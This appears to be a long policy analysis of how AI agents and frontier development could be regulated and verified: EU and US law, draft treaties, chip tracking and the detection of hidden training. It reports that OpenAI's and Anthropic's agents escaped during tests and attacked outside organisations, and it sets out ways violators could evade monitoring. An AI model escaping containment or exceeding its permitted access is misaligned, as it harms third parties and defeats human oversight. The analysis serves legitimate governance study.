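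The Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

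Both companies' agents broke out during tests, and it is disputed whether the Act covers tests. Huxiu explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Many of a developer's duties, such as safety testing and reporting serious incidents, begin only when it places a model on the market. Some lawyers told Euronews that the Act therefore did not cover the incidents.

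Others read it more broadly. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that a model may fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it. Stanciuc reports a narrower theory, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption also excludes tests in "real-world conditions", but the Act has no general definition of that phrase, according to *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*. The Act's procedures are for planned tests with human participants, so they are a poor fit for a test that accidentally spreads to another company's computers.

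OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the authorities as a serious incident, although Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it was required to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks the attack was reportable but that future attacks may not be. If the narrow reading prevails, a developer could use a powerful agent for its own research for months before most of these duties applied. Because an agent could escape before it goes on sale, a law meant to prevent loss of control would have to cover that period.

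### California and rules elsewhere

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The case may help establish whether a developer is legally responsible for what its agents do before release. California alleges fault, but under Aguirre's strict liability, a plaintiff would not have to prove that the safeguards were inadequate.

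Some US states regulate development more directly than the EU does. Huxiu reports that California's SB 53 counts compute used to retrain a model towards the model's total, and that an Illinois law lists development among the activities that trigger it. The main disclosure duties still begin when a developer deploys a model. Before then, the laws rely on companies' assessments of the risks from internal use and on yearly outside audits. At the federal level, President Trump repealed a 2023 order that had required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the accord he signed with six AI companies in September 2026 is voluntary.

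China's draft export controls from October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They would restrict what companies can send abroad, not how freely an agent can act. South Korea and Vietnam have AI laws, and Canada and Brazil have considered them. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes all four, like the EU's, as treating AI as a product and regulating its safety. None of the laws described here sets a general limit on how long an agent may run without a person's approval, so the recruitment firm's unattended week would not in itself break them.

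### Would regulation favour the largest companies?

Large companies can afford lawyers, audits and safety cases more easily than small ones. If approval for a new agent cost $5 million, that would be 0.05% of yearly revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 25% for one with $20 million. Strict liability could also burden small developers more, because a single claim might bankrupt them.

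Aguirre would put most of the burden on the largest models. His caps would directly affect only a few big companies, and a developer whose models used no more than a tenth of the caps could claim ordinary liability. He expects companies to put more effort into smaller, specialised systems, which would leave plenty of room for start-ups. The caps would also prevent the leading companies from using their money to train ever larger models. This is a good way to regulate compute but a weaker way to regulate autonomy, because a three-person company can build a scaffold around someone else's model, and a law that exempted small companies would not cover it.

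In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill to hold developers responsible for disasters such as cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had opposed it. Cohen replied that companies had little to lose from the bill unless their models could cause such harm, so the strength of the opposition suggested that they could. But a company may also object to the cost of compliance or the risk of a mistaken lawsuit. Academics worried that developers would stop releasing models that researchers could download and study. Cohen thought the bill would discourage only the release of models that carried a substantial risk, and that scientists should study those in containment, as they do pathogens.

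### Would the work move abroad?

A developer can often escape a national ban by moving, as Aguirre concedes, but how easily depends on what the law targets. A company might avoid a limit on training by training its model in another country, because the limit applies where the computers are. A limit on autonomy or use can apply where the customer is. If a country prohibited unattended hiring agents, a recruitment firm that used one there would break the law no matter where the developer had trained the model.

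A government can also influence companies by controlling access to a large market. The EU can investigate two American companies because they do business in Europe. Under Aguirre's proposal, a US pause would cover every company that operates in the country or uses chips made there, so a company would gain much less by moving abroad. But a company could also leave a market, or decide that a fine costs less than compliance. A company with yearly sales of $50 billion would face a maximum fine of $1.5 billion under the EU's 3% limit, possibly less than it would lose by delaying an important model for six months. The power to order changes may therefore matter more than the fine.

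Neither approach would stop a developer that had its own chips, served customers elsewhere and worked for a government that wanted it to continue. Aguirre's plan would let the US lift its pause if other countries refused to take similar steps. Cohen thinks the US could stop dangerous planners from being built abroad either by denying other countries the resources to build them or by signing treaties under which those countries adopt similar rules and let others check their compliance.

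## What would an international agreement restrict?

A treaty could restrict developers that no single country's law can stop, but governments would first have to agree on what to forbid. It could limit the compute used in training, research into better training methods, the number of separate projects, or what an AI system may do without a person involved. Most proposals so far would limit advanced AI as a whole, so they would restrict powerful agents only by restricting the models those agents are built on.

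### A halt led by two rivals

The most detailed design is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which includes a draft treaty. Members would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone in their territory from building it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because a developer's intentions are hard to prove, the draft treats unauthorised work above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

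The main limits depend on how many operations a developer uses to train a model.

| Operations used in training | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | Nothing |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Disclosure of the code and data in advance, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 | A ban, unless the treaty's technical body makes an exception, for example for self-driving cars |

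Developers also could not retrain an existing model with more than 10^23 operations. Training Llama 3.1 took about 40 times as much compute as the ban allows, and Aguirre's proposed cap is a thousand times higher than the ban's limit. Scher and colleagues set the level this low partly because better methods keep making models more capable for the same compute. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They describe their numbers as guesses that need further study.

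Suppose a Brazilian university wants to train a language model with 5 × 10^22 operations. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could train it in about five weeks. The university could keep 16 chips wherever it liked, but a larger cluster would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. For a model of this size, the university would still have to disclose its code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and wait for both countries' inspectors to agree. The same 16 chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, so a small unmonitored cluster is not much use for training a banned model.

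A limit on compute weakens as researchers find more efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^22 in three years. The draft therefore bans research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research that would make the treaty harder to verify. Research on applications such as medical diagnosis could continue.

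In a later conference version, Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they worry most about sudden breakthroughs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own. A secret discovery of that size could undermine the limits with little warning.

### Who would decide, and who could stay out?

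An Executive Council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Both would have to agree to any new policy, and either could veto a decision by the technical body. The head of that body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

This arrangement reflects where most frontier AI development takes place, but the rest of the world would be expected to accept rules that two countries control. The Brazilian government would have no vote on the university's model unless the council admitted Brazil as a member.

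The United States and China could not sustain the halt alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company might catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that somebody else might catch up in a couple of years if both countries did. Members would therefore normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. Countries that joined could keep their chips and buy more, provided they accepted monitoring. If a country stayed out and worked towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then take stronger measures to disrupt the work.

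Taiwan is a special case because one of its companies, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. The draft suggests that Taiwan could accept the rules and inspections without becoming a member, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### How would the halt end?

Scher and colleagues don't specify the exact conditions for lifting the halt, which they think could last for decades. Members might first want alignment researchers to have a record of solving problems over many years, and experts to agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. Members might also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence.

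Carlsmith doubts that a halt could last that long, mainly because research is much harder to monitor than chips. If training methods kept improving at their recent rate, a hidden project with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. A halt would probably slow those improvements, but AI that does AI research could speed them up. Carlsmith expects that a large coalition could prevent dangerous systems for at least a few years.

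Carlsmith also argues against waiting for near certainty. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of a disaster unrelated to AI destroying civilisation at roughly 0.1%. If a safe superintelligence would end both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight one gives future generations. Carlsmith thinks the first years of a halt would easily achieve this, but later years might not. He therefore prefers rules that let developers proceed one stage at a time, rather than a single long pause.

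### Designs that need less agreement

Other designs try to restrain rivals without their full consent, or to replace competing projects with one.

| Design | What it would restrict | Who has to take part | What could end the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' halt | Large training runs, unmonitored chip clusters and some research | The United States and China, then nearly every other country | Agreement that superintelligence can be built safely |
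| Amodei's coalition | AI development that breaks the coalition's rules | Democracies, which then press others to join | A decision by the coalition |
| Threatened sabotage | Projects that a rival thinks are dangerous enough to attack | Nobody has to sign anything | A country learning to defend its project |
| One shared project | Competing projects outside it | The countries with leading developers | Joint approval of each new system |

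In 2024, Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would use rewards and pressure to bring other countries into a global system for governing AI. This would not require China's agreement at the start, but the coalition would need enough of an advantage to make its offers and threats matter, so its members would have a reason to keep building powerful AI. Carlsmith worries that any plan relying on AI-powered military dominance could concentrate power dangerously, even in a coalition of democracies. Amodei has since called for coordination with authoritarian governments as well.

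Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang hoped in 2025 that the threat of sabotage would restrain governments. If the United States expected China to disable any project that looked likely to produce superintelligence, it might not start one, and China would face the same threat from the United States. Carlsmith sees an advantage in this arrangement because it could grow out of existing rivalries without a treaty, but he considers it dangerously unstable because it fails once a country can protect its computers. A government might also attack a project because it was ahead, even if its developers were careful.

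Threats could also support a treaty. Carlsmith suggests that members could build their data centres where others could easily attack them, so that if one member expelled the inspectors, the rest could stop it quickly. This might make the promise to hold back more believable, but the treaty would then rely on a threat that could start a war.

Under the third alternative, countries would build advanced AI together. Some supporters call this a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. Members would no longer race each other, but whoever controlled the project could become extremely powerful. Carlsmith contrasts this with ordinary regulation. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and several companies can compete under its rules, whereas a shared project would both build AI and regulate it.

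### Would any of them limit agents?

None of these four designs sets a general limit on how long an AI system may act without a person. The draft treaty does not restrict most scaffolds, because it covers methods that change a model's parameters and specifically excludes techniques, such as prompting, that leave them unchanged. Someone could therefore connect an existing model to email and files and let it run for a week, as the recruitment firm did.

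In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models did not seem able to advance superintelligence much, so controlling training would be enough. That judgement now looks out of date, because Amodei says AI is speeding up AI research. If governments adopted the treaty today, they would also have to stop existing agents from doing the banned research. Scher and colleagues warned that delay would make such controls necessary, and that they would be more invasive.

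International law may already cover some of what agents do. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, written by staff of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, explains that the law prohibits countries from using agents to cause physical harm abroad or to interfere in another country's elections. Countries arguably also have a duty to take reasonable precautions with agents that companies develop on their territory. If a Canadian company's agent escaped from a test and shut down a Norwegian hospital, Norway could argue that Canada had failed in that duty.

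Norway might struggle to get a remedy, however. A company's agent does not act for the state, and a state is usually responsible only for harm it could foresee. No central authority enforces the rules, and political divisions often prevent the UN Security Council from acting. The incidents of 2026 would at least make it harder for a government to claim that an escape was unforeseeable.

### The approval problem

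Any agreement that allows further development needs someone to judge whether a new system is safe. Within one country, a company can give its safety case to a regulator without showing it to competitors. Carlsmith points out that this is much harder between rival countries, because they may not trust any international body to keep their secrets.

A thorough review of new training methods could help a country that is breaking the agreement. Suppose an American company wants to train a model with a method that needs a tenth of the usual compute. An international panel may have to study the method to judge the risk. If a panel member passes it to a hidden project in China, that project would need only a tenth as many chips to do the same work. China would have the same worry about its own companies' methods.

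The draft treaty reduces this danger while the halt lasts. Inspectors could examine a developer's code and data but could not take copies away. The models would be fairly small and use approved methods, so they should contain fewer valuable secrets. The danger would return when members wanted to build something more powerful. The United States and China would then have to agree on whether it was safe, and each could refuse if the other withheld too much information.

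Carlsmith considers several ways around this, all with drawbacks. Countries could share their methods freely, but the leader would lose its advantage and could not get it back if the agreement collapsed. They could refuse to approve anything, though governments might then be less willing to join. A coalition could approve its own systems and impose limits on everyone else, which would protect its secrets but concentrate power. AI might also help evaluate a system without revealing how it works, if both sides trusted the evaluating AI.

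Limits on autonomy might require less disclosure. To check that an agent stops for a person after every 200 actions, an inspector would need its activity logs but not necessarily the method used to train it. Those logs could contain secrets, especially if an army or intelligence agency ran the agent. Checking compliance with such a rule also would not establish whether the model was safe to build.

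### Where diplomacy stands

So far, governments have mostly agreed to talk and to compare tests. In September 2026, 22 leaders from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Kenya and Singapore, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the president of Finland published. They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call countries together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. They did not say where those thresholds should be or what countries should do after meeting.

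Civil society groups asked for much more on September 29. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* gives the number of supporters. They want an immediate halt to the development, deployment and sale of frontier AI, and they also ask investors to stop paying for it. The statement, which appears in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), sets five conditions for ending the halt:

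- Independent experts certify models before release, including the means to contain them and shut them down.
- Companies disclose serious incidents, failed tests and their spending on safety.
- Companies must prevent harm to human rights and the environment, and they and their executives are liable if they fail.
- Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, such as AI improving itself faster than people can contain it.
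- Critical sectors such as health and finance have strict controls on AI.

This proposal comes closer than the draft treaty to limiting agents specifically, because it defines frontier AI as "advanced or autonomous" models that could cause severe or widespread harm. But it gives no measure of autonomy, so a government that adopted the definition would still have to decide whether it covered the recruitment agent.

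The Paris Call of November 9 is much more modest. According to the text Canada's prime minister published, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it. So did ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and four civil society groups, including LawZero. The signers promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive results, and follow national authorities' safety standards. The framework would cover risks from "growing autonomy" and loss of control. It could help countries measure a model's autonomy, but the signers did not agree on a limit.

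The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. The Next Web also reported that it contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. More countries and companies can still sign, but their signatures would not add deadlines or limits.

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that this meant common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to evaluate and verify risks. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to get governments to agree.

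The Barbados summit also showed why poorer countries might resist a strict treaty. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed regional pools of chips for countries that have few. The draft treaty's monitored facilities could house these pools. But a country that needed American and Chinese permission to train a medium-sized model would have little of the independence Mottley called for.

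The US government has shown no interest in a binding agreement. At the UN meetings in September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). Trump's accord with AI companies is voluntary. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. Aguirre wants each country to license AI companies and exclude those that cannot meet basic safety requirements, without waiting for a treaty.

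China's position is harder to judge. Its leaders are not listed as signers of the September call or the Paris Call, but in July 2025 its government proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. The proposal suggests China is open to an international institution, though not necessarily to one that limits what its companies build. China's draft export controls would not limit the models those companies train at home.

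### A test case: autonomous weapons

For about 14 years, governments have discussed weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. In November 2026, a week of talks in Geneva ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by such weapons, but the attempt failed. Countries did not commit to binding rules, although activists said most countries supported work towards a treaty.

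Activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, and advocacy groups considered Russia the main obstacle. Both countries want more freedom to develop these weapons. The talks took place under a convention that 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can stop an agreement. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, nevertheless called the result a "significant achievement".

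This is the closest comparison because it also concerns how much machines may do without people, and because some of the countries with the most to give up can block the rules. It suggests that broad support from smaller countries will not produce a binding limit on AI agents. Moving the talks elsewhere would remove Russia's veto but would not make Russia or the United States comply. Scher and colleagues propose starting with the United States and China, which would avoid the need for worldwide consensus, but the US government rejects international rules for AI.

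Scher and colleagues cite an earlier ban under the same convention, the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which prohibits countries from using lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies probably lost less by giving up those lasers than they would by giving up autonomous drones. The protocol also does not stop anyone from developing or testing such lasers, whereas a treaty on superintelligence would have to stop every country from building it.

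In other ways, an agreement on superintelligence might be easier. Guterres warns that military AI is within reach of armed groups as well as governments, whereas training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips. A misaligned superintelligence could also kill the people who built it, while an autonomous drone that works as intended harms the enemy. A government that believed superintelligence posed this danger would have its own reason to accept limits on it, even if it still wanted armed drones. A government that didn't believe it would probably resist both treaties.

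## How would limits be verified and enforced?

A government willing to limit AI still needs to know whether its rivals are doing the same. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) reports that when US Vice President JD Vance was asked about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might carry on.

Most proposed checks start with AI chips, because frontier developers need thousands of them and very few companies can make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates such checks on a four-step scale from usable now to speculative. Several that rely on existing business records are usable now, but those that a treaty between rivals would need most are the least developed. Small, easily copied things are also harder to inspect, so research ideas are harder to monitor than chip factories.

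### Chip factories

TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could follow each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If that failed, governments could halt production at a handful of sites. A secret factory is unlikely for now because it would need the same rare machines. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature.

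Governments could start tracking advanced chips with today's technology, but they have not agreed to. US export controls are the closest existing system. They restrict who may buy the chips, but Ansari points out that they provide no way to check where a chip goes after the sale.

Future chips could report their location. A chip that answers a signal from a computer in Frankfurt within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of that computer, because no signal travels faster than light. Barnett wants governments to require location tracking in new chips, and wants a chip to stop working if it cannot confirm where it is. Neither method would find the millions of chips that companies already own.

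### Large data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI looked only for the largest data centres, and those it found hold 15% of the chips.

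Satellites can find a large data centre without its owner's cooperation, mainly by its cooling equipment. This becomes much harder as the site gets smaller.

| Chips at the site, counted as Nvidia H100s | Power it draws | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water chillers, which are unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
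| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

In one test, software that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records can also miss small sites. A constant draw of 10 megawatts stands out, although it could come from a cryptocurrency mine, while a site drawing 0.1 megawatts looks like any of millions of medium-sized businesses. If the owner is hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Their 10,000-chip figure rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be better at finding hidden sites.

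Much smaller sites would matter under a strict treaty, because a hidden container with 100 H100 chips could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about four months.

Inspectors on the ground could find some hidden facilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking buildings against their designs for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Records from suppliers of specialised data centre equipment could also lead inspectors to undeclared sites. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite their distrust, as Barnett notes, but military data centres would be a difficult case. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves because secret data centres are so hard to find.

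### Training runs

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer rents, how long the customer rents them, and how they are connected. Ansari considers these records usable now. They don't cover a company that owns its chips, and a customer could split a large training run among several providers.

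Software can also recognise training from its use of power, memory and network connections. In one set of tests, it identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Those tests took place in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically measured how well the software works when a developer disguises its training.

Researchers are working on checks that would be harder to fool:

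- Inspectors could rerun part of a declared training run and compare the results.
- They could measure the electric current that a chip draws and compare it with the work its owner declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) collected such measurements from an Nvidia H200.
- A device on the network could record everything that enters and leaves a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes one, but so far it is only an outline of a design.
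- A meter inside each chip could count operations against an allowance and stop the chip when the allowance runs out.

Meters built into chips would be the most direct check on a compute limit. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that enough of the new chips would enter use after another four years. On that estimate, if work began in January 2027, the meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. In the meantime, the EU's compute threshold depends on developers to report their own figures honestly.

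All these methods work best when training takes place in one large cluster. Suppose 100 sites each had 16 H100s, few enough to escape monitoring under the draft treaty. If they could work together without losing any speed, they would reach 10^24 operations in about a week. In practice, slow connections between sites would make training much slower, but frontier companies are publishing ways to reduce the slowdown. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent violator might disguise the traffic.

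### Running a permitted model

Barnett argues that it is much easier to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to control its use afterwards. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run. Its weights might take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also make many copies during training, so a government that ordered a developer to delete a model could not prove to a rival that every copy was gone.

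Attested computing can at least show which model is running. A protected part of the computer produces a signed record that a particular model gave a particular answer, and an outsider can check the signature. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that companies could comply within two or three years if a regulator required this. Google and Amazon already sell the underlying technology to cloud customers but do not offer it in their main AI model services. Anthropic and OpenAI do not document offering it.

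Even a perfect record of the model and its compute would not show whether the model is working as an agent. For example, the recruitment firm connected a chatbot's model to its email and left it alone for a week. The developer may have trained that model within every limit, and the signed record would correctly identify it. The same chips could use the same number of operations to answer questions from a thousand people or to let one agent reject a thousand job applicants. A compute limit restricts how capable a model is likely to be, but it does not restrict how much freedom the user gives it.

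### Scaffolds

Ansari's 20 mechanisms all concern hardware. An agent's scaffold can run on a recruitment firm's laptop while the model runs in a data centre hundreds of miles away, so tracking AI chips would not find the scaffold.

The most useful evidence would be a log of what the system did and when a person stepped in. A company that hosts the model can see customers' requests, and might notice an account that sends them all night, each containing the result of the previous action. A customer could hide this pattern by using several accounts, or could write a program that pretends to be the person giving approval. Even an accurate log can show only that someone pressed "approve", not that they read what they were approving.

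Inspectors could copy the logs to a system that the operator cannot alter and then interview the people who supposedly gave approval. They could also send test requests that a careful person should reject. These checks would be practical at a bank or a power company, but expensive across thousands of small firms. Agents that developers use in their own laboratories are a separate problem, because outsiders cannot see those logs unless the developer gives them access.

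### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to give outside evaluators access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

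In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its findings independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This kind of access could reveal things that satellites and chip meters would not, such as how long a developer lets its own agents run before a person checks their work.

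The arrangements are voluntary, however, and an evaluator that wants to keep its access has some reason to avoid upsetting the company. Six people also cannot read everything that thousands of agents do, so they depend partly on the company's own records and monitoring software. And the Chinese government would have little reason to trust evaluators that American companies had chosen. A law could make access compulsory, and a treaty could let each side send its own inspectors.

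### Research ideas

Research is the hardest thing to check, because someone can improve a training method on a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research they want to ban. If a government recruited many of the best of them into a secret programme, others might notice their absence from public work. Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs that the treaty allows, which would suggest that someone had done banned research.

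Governments could start interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers without any new technology. But researchers could move to a country that refuses to take part, and a state could hide its own programme behind military secrecy. Interviews would also reveal much less if AI systems can do the research themselves, because a government would not need many researchers.

Carlsmith thinks that becoming highly confident that nobody is doing secret research would take surveillance that is itself frightening, much more so than the tracking of chips. Even accurate surveillance would harm many innocent people. Suppose a government monitors the messages of 20,000 researchers, 20 of whom are breaking the rules, and its software wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 200 innocent researchers and at most 20 guilty ones, and investigators would then search through the private lives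 of everyone flagged.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian government could abuse the tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely without limits on AI development and people can control it. Surveillance could also outlast the danger that justified it, so a time limit would be sensible too.

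### How quickly could a violator catch up?

Carlsmith's estimates of how soon a hidden project could match a paused leader rely on *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months. Suppose a leader pauses after training a model with 100 units of compute, and a violator has 10. The violator would need 50 units to match that model after 8 months, 25 after 16 and 12.5 after 24, so it would catch up after about 27 months. A violator with one unit would take about 53 months.

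The study's 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months. This gives a range of 17 to 47 months for the violator with a tenth of the leader's compute and 33 to 93 months for the one with a hundredth.

Several newer estimates are faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 tests of AI models and found that the compute needed falls to about a sixth each year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho puts the figure at a tenth. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates about a twentieth, although its title suggests a sixtieth. The table shows what each estimate would mean if the violator's compute stayed the same.

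| Estimate | Compute needed after a year | Violator with 10% draws level | Violator with 1% draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 35% | 27 months | 53 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 17% | 15 months | 31 months |
| Epoch AI | 10% | 12 months | 24 months |
| MIRI | 5% | 9 months | 18 months |

None of these numbers is reliable. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and Ho's 80% interval for the compute needed runs from a half to a fiftieth of the previous year's amount. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could therefore be anywhere from 7 to 40 months behind. A commenter on the MIRI post objected that its highest figures depend on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily improve on them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence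 Explosion* (2026) supports a slower rate, finding that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls to about a third each year after allowing for better hardware.

A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that most of the improvements they tested help small and large models about equally, but most of the gains they could explain came from two changes that work much better in large models. An earlier study estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for gains of less than 100 times in small models. Their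 conclusion about large models extrapolates far beyond their experiments. It matters most for small groups, since a state with a tenth of the leader's compute could still train large models.

A violator would also have less to copy if the leading country stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up instead of six, because it has less to learn as the gap closes.

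A violator would also catch up faster if it used AI for more of the research or got more chips. At the eight-month rate, a violator that started with 10% of the leader's compute would catch up in 16 months instead of 27 if it doubled its own compute every year.

Gan's model shows how this could undermine an agreement even if nobody cheats at first. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so either could advance faster if it later cheated. If the follower started cheating after two years of pause, it would catch up in less than six months instead of 12. In Gan's example, the agreement is worthwhile for both countries only while the leader would have about seven months to respond, which is true for the first 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The numbers are illustrative, but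 they suggest that negotiators should limit the number of chips as well as their use, or plan to tighten the checks every year.

### From licences to sanctions

Finding a violation achieves little unless someone can stop it or punish the violator. Within a country, a regulator can withdraw a developer's licence. Some researchers propose building the licence into the chips, which would stop working unless an authority renewed it. This could quickly halt an illegal training run, but it would also let the authority, or anyone who stole its digital keys, shut down chips that hospitals and businesses rely on.

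Fines deter violations only if they are large enough to make up for the chance of escaping them. Suppose a company would gain $200 million from an illegal training run and regulators catch one violator in four. If the company could keep its gains, the fine would have to exceed $800 million to make cheating unprofitable. A fine that large might bankrupt a small company that had made an honest mistake, but a smaller one might be an acceptable expense for a frontier developer. Liability has the added problem that it usually takes effect only after someone is harmed.

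Governments cannot fine a rival state, so they would have to pressure it in other ways, such as using export controls to deny it new chips. But Ansari warns that buyers can get chips through other countries, rent computing power abroad or combine many weaker chips. Controls also give the excluded country a reason to build its own chip industry. If it succeeded, the supply chain would be harder to monitor.

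Economic sanctions would add to the penalties for cheating. But they would hurt people who had no part in the decision to cheat, and the countries imposing them would lose trade. They also take time to work. If a violator needs only six months to catch up, sanctions that take a year to cause serious damage will not stop it, though the threat of them might have deterred it.

### Sabotage and force

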